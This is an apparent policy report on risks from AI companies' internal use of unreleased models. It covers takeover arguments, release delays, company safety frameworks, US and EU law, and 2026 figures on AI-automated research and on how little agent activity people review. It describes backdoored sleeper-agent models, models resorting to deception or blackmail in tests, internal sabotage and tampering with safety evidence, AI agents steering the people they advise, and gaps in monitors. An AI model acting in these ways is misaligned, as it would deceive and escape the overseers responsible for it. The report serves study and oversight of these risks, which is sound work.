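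The premise that outsiders see little of internal use was probably the best supported of all, and it has held up since. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that outsiders can see what a released model does, whereas an internal model leaves no visible traces. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found that outside reviewers still largely could not assess the risks of internal use before release. However, this lack of visibility makes it harder for outsiders to check the other premises.

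The conclusion was conjecture in 2025, and it doesn't follow from the four premises alone. The system would also have to be misaligned in a lasting way, capable enough to act on its goals, and able to get past people inside the company, who can see far more than outsiders can. Delaney and colleagues suggest that those people might not notice because AI systems could work at a pace that strains human oversight. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff do notice, but the committee in charge votes to carry on.

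AI Frontiers cited some experimental evidence that models could behave badly. In one study, researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved when they met a particular trigger. In another, Anthropic tested 16 leading models, and all of them sometimes resorted to deception or even blackmail when that served their goals. The sleeper agents show that safety tests can miss a hidden behaviour, but the researchers had put the behaviour there deliberately. The blackmail occurred in artificial test situations. Neither result shows how often a model would develop secret aims by itself, or whether it could carry out a long plan while skilled people were watching.

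Even if every step of the argument holds, an AI that gains the means to take over still has to use them. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 is beyond OpenBrain's control by December 2027, but it still needs soldiers, politicians and factories to complete a takeover. So the argument, if it is right, helps identify where people may lose their last good chance to intervene, but it is much less useful for predicting where the visible disaster would happen.

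### How long do companies hold models back?

Under this argument, a misaligned AI has until its release to gain an advantage, so it matters how long that usually is. Stix and colleagues relied mainly on two examples. They estimated the period at six months for GPT-4, and OpenAI had held back Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording, for more than a year. They acknowledged that they had "limited evidence". Voice Engine is also a poor example for the takeover argument, since a tool that copies voices can't do AI research, and OpenAI had a more ordinary reason to hold it back, which was the risk of impersonation.

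Later sources give more figures, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| Model | Period measured | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training to release | About 7 months | Redwood Research |
| GPT-4 | Availability inside OpenAI before release | About 6 months | Stix and colleagues |
| Voice Engine | Held back by OpenAI | More than a year | Stix and colleagues |
| o1 | Kept secret by OpenAI | 10 months | Redwood Research |
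| GPT-5 | METR's access before release | 3 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal version to public announcement | 6 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |

The figures for o1 and for GPT-4's training come from Redwood Research's post *How useful is the information you get*. It concludes that people who work at AI companies used to know much that outsiders didn't, but that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them. The likely cause is competition, since a company that waits may lose customers to a rival with a similar model. This conclusion is compatible with Shlegeris's earlier warning at Redwood about internal rogue deployments, because a rogue deployment could start on the first day of internal use.

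Delaney and colleagues also wrote that the internal period has become shorter, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They compared GPT-4's six months with the three weeks for which METR, an outside safety tester, had access to GPT-5. As they noted, OpenAI may have had the model in-house for longer. Three weeks is therefore a minimum, and GPT-5 could in principle have been used inside OpenAI for as long as GPT-4 was.

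The dates for Mythos Preview are firmer. An early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It said it had no plans to sell the model widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. This limited release is close to the adaptation buffer that AI Frontiers had proposed eight months earlier.

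AI Frontiers had predicted that companies would keep their best models to themselves, because a company has little reason to sell its rivals a tool that speeds up research. Anthropic's decision to withhold its model from the general public partly fits that prediction, but the reason it gave was the danger of misuse. A company could have both reasons and mention only one in public, as the fictional company OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and outsiders can't easily tell when this is happening.

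The evidence up to 2026 doesn't show that companies are holding models back for longer. If anything, delays seem to be getting shorter, except for a few models that companies consider too dangerous to sell. This weakens the argument that danger will build up unseen before release, but it doesn't remove the danger from internal use, which continues after release.

A delay measured in weeks can also understate a company's lead if research speeds up. If AI makes research ten times faster, as it does by the middle of *AI 2027*, a six-week delay allows as much progress as 60 weeks did before. That is about twice what OpenAI could have done in the seven months between finishing GPT-4's main training and releasing it. A company could therefore release its models sooner after training than it ever has and still have a larger lead over what the public can use.

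## When did company frameworks and laws begin to cover internal use?

Anthropic had rules for the internal use of dangerous models in September 2023, more than a year before METR and Apollo warned that checking models at release was too late. American state laws that explicitly cover internal use followed in 2025. A developer's rules may only mention internal use, or they may include a promise to report on it or a promise not to start it until certain safeguards are in place. Over three years, Anthropic has described the danger from internal use in increasing detail, while moving away from promising safeguards before internal use begins and towards promising reports on it.

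### Anthropic's first policy

Two months after the White House commitments, Anthropic (2023) published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorted models into safety levels based loosely on those the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. A model that could only play chess would be at level 1 and need no precautions. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its best model, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but wasn't likely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to replicating itself.

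Each level had two sets of precautions. Containment measures addressed the danger of merely having the model, because someone might steal it or it might escape "during internal use". Deployment measures, which Anthropic labelled "Required for internal/external use", addressed the danger of using it. Under this policy, Larch would need its deployment measures in May, when the company's engineers start using it, rather than in November, when it goes on sale.

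For a level-3 model, these measures would require expert testers to try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail. Anthropic would run its automated misuse detection on its own staff's use as well as on customers'. It would also log everything the model read and wrote internally, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use or "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Anthropic set out these measures nine months before Shlegeris wrote about rogue deployments.

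So safety frameworks did give internal use some attention before 2025. However, the level-3 rules didn't yet apply to any of Anthropic's models, and most of the policy concerned misuse and theft. Anthropic thought a level-3 model was unlikely to get past even simple security by itself. It guessed that a level-4 model might be able to do AI research on its own, but defined this as a danger of theft too, because the weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". In that passage, the harm comes from somebody else's research programme, not Anthropic's own.

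### From replication to research

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.4, from July 2026, was the newest as of mid-November. The first major revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect in October 2024. Its deployment rules still covered "internal users (i.e., our employees)", but the requirements for internal use were less strict. Systems open to the general public had to pass intensive expert testing, while for internal use Anthropic would rely on access controls and monitoring.

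The same revision replaced the self-replication threshold with one for AI research. Anthropic no longer thought that self-replication, at the level it had first considered, justified level-3 safeguards. A model that reached that level would get more tests, and Anthropic would speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. A model would cross the new threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress. It would then need at least level-3 security, and Anthropic expected to also require a strong argument about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

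This matches the wider change in how analysts pictured the AI. A replication test measures whether a model could survive outside the company, while the new threshold concerned whether it could do the company's own work. But the deployment rules of 2024 still addressed people misusing the model. Anthropic mentioned an AI that "attempts to subvert the goals of its operators" only as an example of a risk it might address later.

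In March 2025, about two weeks before Apollo published its report, Anthropic split its research threshold in two, setting the lower one at the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. By May, Anthropic had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to make an argument for models at this level that it had previously only expected to make. It would identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. In a note on the May revision, Anthropic explained that the danger at this threshold came from AI systems engaging in "autonomous internal sabotage" and generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

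The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model had reached a threshold. If they decided to deploy it, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, but they didn't need anyone else's approval.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, because the company would do much of the work the threshold required without first having to agree that a model had crossed it. Two weeks after publishing the report on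 Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

### Reports in place of conditions

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to stop training or deploying if it couldn't. In its February 2026 rewrite, it argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. It therefore divided the policy into measures it would take regardless and recommendations for the whole industry, which it hopes to follow but doesn't promise to follow alone.

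Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now addresses the danger from internal use separately. It describes AI systems with so much trust and access that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects that, in the near future, these will mainly be systems "extensively used within major AI companies". Such systems could influence how the company trains its next models and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe. Apollo and IAPS made a similar argument in 2025.

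Anthropic recommends that a developer in this position make a strong argument that its AI systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument might rest on what the systems can't do. Later, it would probably need code review, limits on what each system can access, and close monitoring. For models that can automate research, Anthropic also recommends controls strong enough to restrain employees, including the chief executive. But on sabotage, Anthropic itself commits only to describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the stricter recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

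The descriptions go into Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each one, the company must explain what its models could do, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The reports cover every publicly available model and some that the company uses only internally.

Anthropic has changed which internal models its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers. In February, version 3.0 covered an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. Version 3.4 covers an internal model if its risks related to misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Both versions cover, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

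The newer test avoids repetition, but it is narrower. Suppose one Risk Report covers an internal model called Alder, which is riskier than anything on sale, and the company then develops Larch, which is about as risky as Alder. Larch belongs in the next report under the February wording because it is riskier than the public models, but it may not under the July wording unless the company uses it for large-scale autonomous research. An internal model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon also doesn't meet the July test.

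If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion. If Larch starts work in May and the company reaches its conclusion on 1 July, the analysis is due by 31 July. If the company takes until October, Larch may have been writing training software for five months before the 30 days begin. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to use Larch internally still seems reasonable.

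Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It describes the company's models and safeguards as they were 30 days earlier, on 15 July, the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic introduced this gap in July so that report writers wouldn't have to rush to analyze very recent changes. A careful report with month-old information may well be more useful than a hurried one, but a month is a long time if internal use lasts only six weeks before release, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview.

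| Version | Words on internal use | What triggers the duty | Duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "Required for internal/external use" | Model reaches level 3 | Pass expert testing; log and monitor all internal use | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "internal users (i.e., our employees)" | Model reaches a threshold for weapons or AI research | For weapons, access controls and monitoring of internal use; for research, stronger security | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
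| 2.2, May 2025 | "autonomous internal sabotage" | Model could replace an entry-level researcher | Stronger security; a written case on misalignment | The same two people |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | Internal model poses significant risks beyond the public models' | Cover it in Risk Reports; publish a discussion within 30 days | The same two people; sometimes the board and the trust as well |
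| 3.4, July 2026 | "extensively used within major AI companies" | Its misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports | Cover it in Risk Reports; publish an analysis within 30 days if it exceeds all earlier public analyses | The same two people; sometimes the board and the trust as well |

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring a model to pass a test before staff may use it. Version 3.4 contains no such test. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to examine Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, but the policy doesn't require it to do so again.

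Reports are subject to some checks. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, so the people who approve a report know that many colleagues can compare it with what they see at work. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review. Anthropic must also arrange one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outside reader couldn't judge its conclusions.

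### When would Anthropic have to stop?

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in a few situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. Because the promise covers development, it could presumably stop internal use as well as release.

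A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if models normally improve by a factor of 9 each year, through three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, progress has doubled when they improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

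In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not cross the threshold by this route if AI sped up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, kept overall progress at its old rate. This applies even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the old trend might continue. This test is a fair way to detect an explosion in AI abilities, but a poor way to measure how much a company depends on its AI systems. A misaligned model that does most of the research has the same opportunities for sabotage whether overall progress is fast or slow.

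According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. That is consistent with METR's recent estimate that the company's progress has roughly doubled. Even if it met that definition, Anthropic would have to delay only if one of its conditions about competitors also held, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

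### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set a risk limit for deploying a model and a higher limit for continuing to develop it, so the company could keep a model internally that was too risky to deploy. The April 2025 version explicitly covered significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. It also called for safeguards during the development of any model at the highest risk level, "critical", whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

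Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company had been reviewing the case for a dangerous model's safety before launching it to the public. In September 2025, a new version of the framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This is a check on internal use itself, which goes further than listing internal agents. But the company decides what counts as large-scale, and a model might do a lot of work before its use is classified that way.

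### What does "deploy" mean in law?

Laws that cover internal use are harder for a company to avoid than its own policies, which it can rewrite when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

In their April 2025 report, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 AI laws and bills in the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could usually be read to mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. A regulator or court would still have to choose the broad reading, and a company would probably prefer the narrow one, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

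In January 2026, Kwon and Casper returned to the question in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. By then the EU had a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI. Kwon and Casper studied these and a US federal bill, and found three gaps. The rules were often unclear about whether they covered internal use, they relied on checks at fixed times although internal systems keep changing, and they left regulators dependent on what companies chose to tell them.

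### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Duties for a system can begin when a company puts it "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this covers a company that deploys a system internally in the EU.

It is less clear how the Act treats general-purpose models, because its article on scope mentions them only in connection with "placing on the market", which sounds like release. But under a passage in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market once the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal model usually needs tools, permissions and connections to the company's servers to do any work. On this reading, Larch becomes part of a system in May, when the engineers connect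 it to their code repository, so it is legally on the market six months before anyone can buy it.

Two exemptions complicate matters:

- The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. A company might argue that Larch is only helping to develop the next model. Kwon and Casper reply that this exemption describes work done before any deployment, and Larch is already in use.
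- The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. This would suit a model that researchers had deliberately made deceptive in order to study deception. Kwon and Casper don't think it suits a system that speeds up commercial product development.

These readings are sensible, but nobody has tested them. A company could dispute them because AI research at a frontier developer is often both scientific and commercial. Location may also matter. If all the people and computers using Larch are in California, the company could argue that it puts nothing into service in the EU until it launches there.

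The Code of Practice, approved in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout "the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They must evaluate a model again if they greatly change the computing power behind it or what it can access and do. Giving Larch permission to edit training software could be such a change, so the Code addresses the privileged access that worried Apollo. But companies set their own levels of acceptable risk and decide whether a change is important enough to undermine their earlier case for safety.

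The Code is weaker on disclosure to regulators. According to Kwon and Casper, a company must submit a detailed report when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of safety procedures, plus reports of any serious incidents. But Kwon and Casper also argue that most internal models already count as being on the market. If they are right, the detailed report should be due for those models too. If regulators don't ask for one, they are in practice counting a model as on the market only when customers can use it.

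The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU later postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. In it, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count as deployment at all. The legislators dealt with it separately, and they placed four duties on large frontier developers:

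- A developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- It must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- When it reports a safety incident, it must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.
- Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

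This is much more explicit than the European law. It also requires the review of assessments at the right time, before extensive internal use begins. But after its review, a developer may go ahead whatever it found, unless its own framework prevents it. The law also doesn't define "extensively". It could refer to the number of people using a model, how long they have used it, how much work it does or how heavily the company relies on the results. Two engineers trying out Larch in May probably doesn't count as extensive use, and Larch drafting most changes to the training software surely does. The company can say that extensive use began in almost any week in between.

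A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but the quarterly summaries it gives the state about internal use are confidential.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, does reach internal use. Its governor signed it in December 2025, and Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use almost identical to California's, including the undefined "extensively". The differences are mostly about how the state finds out:

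- New York requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California has no register.
- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- California protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and makes developers provide an anonymous channel for them. New York's law has no such protection.
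- New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

For internal use, California's whistleblower protection may be more useful than New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A company has to recognise an incident before it can report one, whereas an employee might object while everything is still going as planned. But the protection may not cover an engineer who uses Larch every day and has no responsibility for safety.

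The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). Developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News in "NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce" (October 2026).

### A federal bill with a gap at the centre

Two US senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the day SB 53 became law. It addresses takeover more directly than the other measures, since it would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems for "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenarios". Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request.

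The bill's main penalty, by contrast, would ban companies from deploying a system that hadn't met the requirements, and "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper argue that if a company trained an enormous model and used it only to automate its own research, it would probably have to take part in the evaluations, but the ban wouldn't apply while the model stayed in-house. The bill would thus introduce tests for scheming but have the least power over the systems with the best opportunity to scheme. In January 2026 it was still only a proposal.

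| Rule | Status | How internal use comes in | Main duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose duties apply since August 2025 | Putting a system into service "for own use" | Assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life | Nobody has tested the reading; little detail on internal models |
| California, SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | "Internal use" named separately from deployment | Review before extensive internal use; summary every quarter | No definition of "extensively"; no independent check |
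| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Almost the same wording | Almost the same, plus registration | The same, and limited to models with a link to New York |
| Federal Risk Evaluation Act | Proposal in January 2026 | Developing an advanced system for use in commerce | Give materials to evaluators on request | The ban applies only once a system leaves the developer |

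### Systems that don't stand still

A company has reasons to keep each version of the software it sells stable and to announce the next one, but much less reason to do this with a tool for its own engineers. Suppose the company assesses Larch in May, when it can read code but not change it. In June, engineers train it further on the company's own software. In July it gets permission to start small experiments, and in August it begins giving instructions to other AI agents. No single step seems very important, but by September the assessment no longer describes the system in use. Different teams may also have made their own versions, with different permissions.

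California and New York require a summary every three months, the most frequent requirement in these laws. They also require companies to publish their own criteria for deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures. The EU relies more on events, such as a model getting new tools. Both approaches depend on the developer deciding that a change matters. So does Anthropic's 30-day rule, which takes effect only once the company concludes that a model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed.

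Internal deployment may have no clear first day, because a model can go from an experiment to something the company relies on without anybody formally deciding to deploy it. Kwon and Casper accept that this problem comes partly from the difficulty of separating research from deployment, and not only from bad drafting. For example, when Larch fixes a training program, it does useful work and also gives the company data for improving Larch. If lawmakers treated every such use as deployment, they might burden ordinary research, including safety research.

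### What can a regulator find out?

Whether a law applies to an internal system can depend on how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how the company uses it, and only the company knows these things. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying the developers, but the state still won't learn from it which systems they run internally.

The quarterly summaries should help, but neither state has an independent way to check them. A company sends its conclusions and can withhold the test results and incident logs they are based on. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in, and with medicine, where companies submit detailed plans for drug trials before and during testing. In both industries, regulators are involved well before the public uses a product.

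The laws also don't specify what a useful summary would contain. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report an internal model's capabilities and safety mitigations, and how they use and govern it. They designed this list for both public documents and the confidential reports under the Californian, New York and European rules. They also examine the risks of disclosing each kind of information and how to reduce those risks. For Larch, a good summary might describe how well it writes training software, how many copies are running, what they can change without approval, and who can shut them down.

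In November 2026, companies were still choosing their own measures of internal AI use. Pistillo and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale of automation and estimates that AI is at least a collaborator in over 90% of it. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each day of human work. Both figures suggest very heavy internal use, but nobody can convert one into the other or tell which company uses AI more.

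Figures on human oversight are just as hard to compare. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, roughly one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions for review. OpenAI's share looks larger, but people may not read every escalated session closely. Good monitors might also pick out the few transcripts that matter, so a low share doesn't prove that oversight is poor. To judge the oversight, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors miss something.

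Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a minimum standard, so that companies report the same things. They would focus the standard on how much reviewing and decision-making companies have handed to AI agents. Companies could report these figures directly to the government or include them in the reports that state laws already require. The second option would let regulators compare parts of those reports.

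Pistillo and colleagues expect that companies may soon begin to delegate important decisions to AI agents, including the decision to deploy a model internally, because waiting for people slows the work down. Today a senior person, such as a chief executive or a Responsible Scaling Officer, makes that decision, and the frameworks and laws depend on having such a person to hold responsible. An agent with that authority could approve a successor with too few safeguards, and the company's next report on internal use might be based on the agent's own assessment.

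## What evidence is there that danger can begin before release?

In 2025, the case for danger before release depended mostly on reasoning about AI systems that did not yet exist. By November 2026, people could check it against events. Companies had published figures on how much of their own work AI was doing, METR had examined four developers' internal models, and AI systems in training and testing had reached other organisations' computers without permission.

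### What do companies report about themselves?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, gives some of the most detailed figures. The company rates its AI research on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, ranging from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full automation).

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the levels that matter most here. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Larch would be working at AL3 if an engineer asked it to rewrite one part of a training program, then checked the result and fitted it into the rest. It would be working at AL4 if the engineer asked why training was slow and Larch came back with a tested fix. At AL5, Larch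 would notice the problem itself, fix it and put the new program into use without human involvement.

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% just six months earlier. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that AI at least collaborates in 90% or more of the work, so in roughly two thirds it collaborated without leading (AL3). Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. "Leads" therefore suggests more independence than Claude has, since a person still chooses the task and supervises it.

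About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. That is already more than the "thousands" of copies that OpenBrain runs in January 2027 in *AI 2027*, though the comparison is loose because the number of agents doesn't measure how much they get done. Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic report, according to which Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. They also report that by November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

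OpenAI's figure of 5.7 AI workdays for each human workday is an average. Pistillo and colleagues describe one large project, in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-checked solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. One person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. A computer can confirm that the proof is valid without anyone reading all that text, but this check doesn't show what else the agents were doing.

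There are also signs that AI systems still depend on people. OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026). Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not yet reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without help.

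All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic compiled its research index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. The amount of code written is also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic conceded that an eightfold increase in code was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, The Decoder reported. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, but Anthropic thought the true number was somewhat lower.

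Companies don't always exaggerate. In February, Anthropic reached a reassuring conclusion about the risks of automated research, which METR (2026) found it hadn't adequately supported. The staff survey it relied on had too few respondents, among other faults, so it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

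### How much of this activity do people check?

Pistillo and colleagues use the word "handoff" for the process by which a company delegates AI research to its agents until no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of it. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing the work and making decisions. Companies have gone furthest in delegating the work itself, and people still make the most important decisions. Review falls in between, and Anthropic has published enough numbers for a rough calculation.

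The 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week are one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

People review about 50 of them, so the share is between:

50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%, or one in a million

50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%, or one in two million

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues say that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. Anthropic's calculated share is 100 to 200 times smaller than that upper bound. The bound also covers OpenAI, which appears to escalate a larger share of its coding agents' sessions.

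The figure covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It excludes the checking engineers do when they read Larch's code before accepting it. How carefully they read will vary, and Anthropic itself has reported that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

The 50 transcripts aren't a random sample either. Other AI systems filter and summarise the 100,000 flagged ones, and people get the cases that seem most urgent. A separate monitor examines actions before agents carry them out. According to Mint, it checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions in a month, or nearly 700 a day. Many may have been harmless mistakes or false alarms, and we can't tell from this figure how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

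Apollo has tested two of these automatic systems, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, by planting failures in records of real agent activity and counting how many the monitor missed. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who back them up. They suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The US airport security agency does something similar, projecting images of fake weapons onto its screeners' X-ray displays.

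They also worry that an emergency could produce more flags than human reviewers could handle. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that handled 50 a week would take 100 weeks to read them all. A company would presumably find more reviewers long before then, but it couldn't train many of them in a few hours.

Asking people to approve decisions may help less than it seems, because they might simply approve what the AI recommends. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, experimenters secretly assigned each AI agent an option to favour, and the people it was advising chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that a person's approval is weak evidence of independent judgement, though it doesn't show that staff would approve a dangerous deployment.

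### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, records of how much its staff used agents, and around 15 interviews. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

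Part of the evidence for METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, which left AI assistance as the likely main one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's doubts about its own result. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

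The acceleration was harder to see from outside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had data on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and the newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

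This is good evidence for two premises that analysts put forward in 2025, that a company uses its best systems internally first and that outsiders see little of them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence of the size of the effect, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. But the polls do show that employees were already using an unreleased model in their jobs.

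The evidence for a misaligned AI gaining control of research is much weaker. METR understood that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Most of the acceleration came from AI helping people. METR also saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times as new data arrived.

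Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and might help others speed up too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

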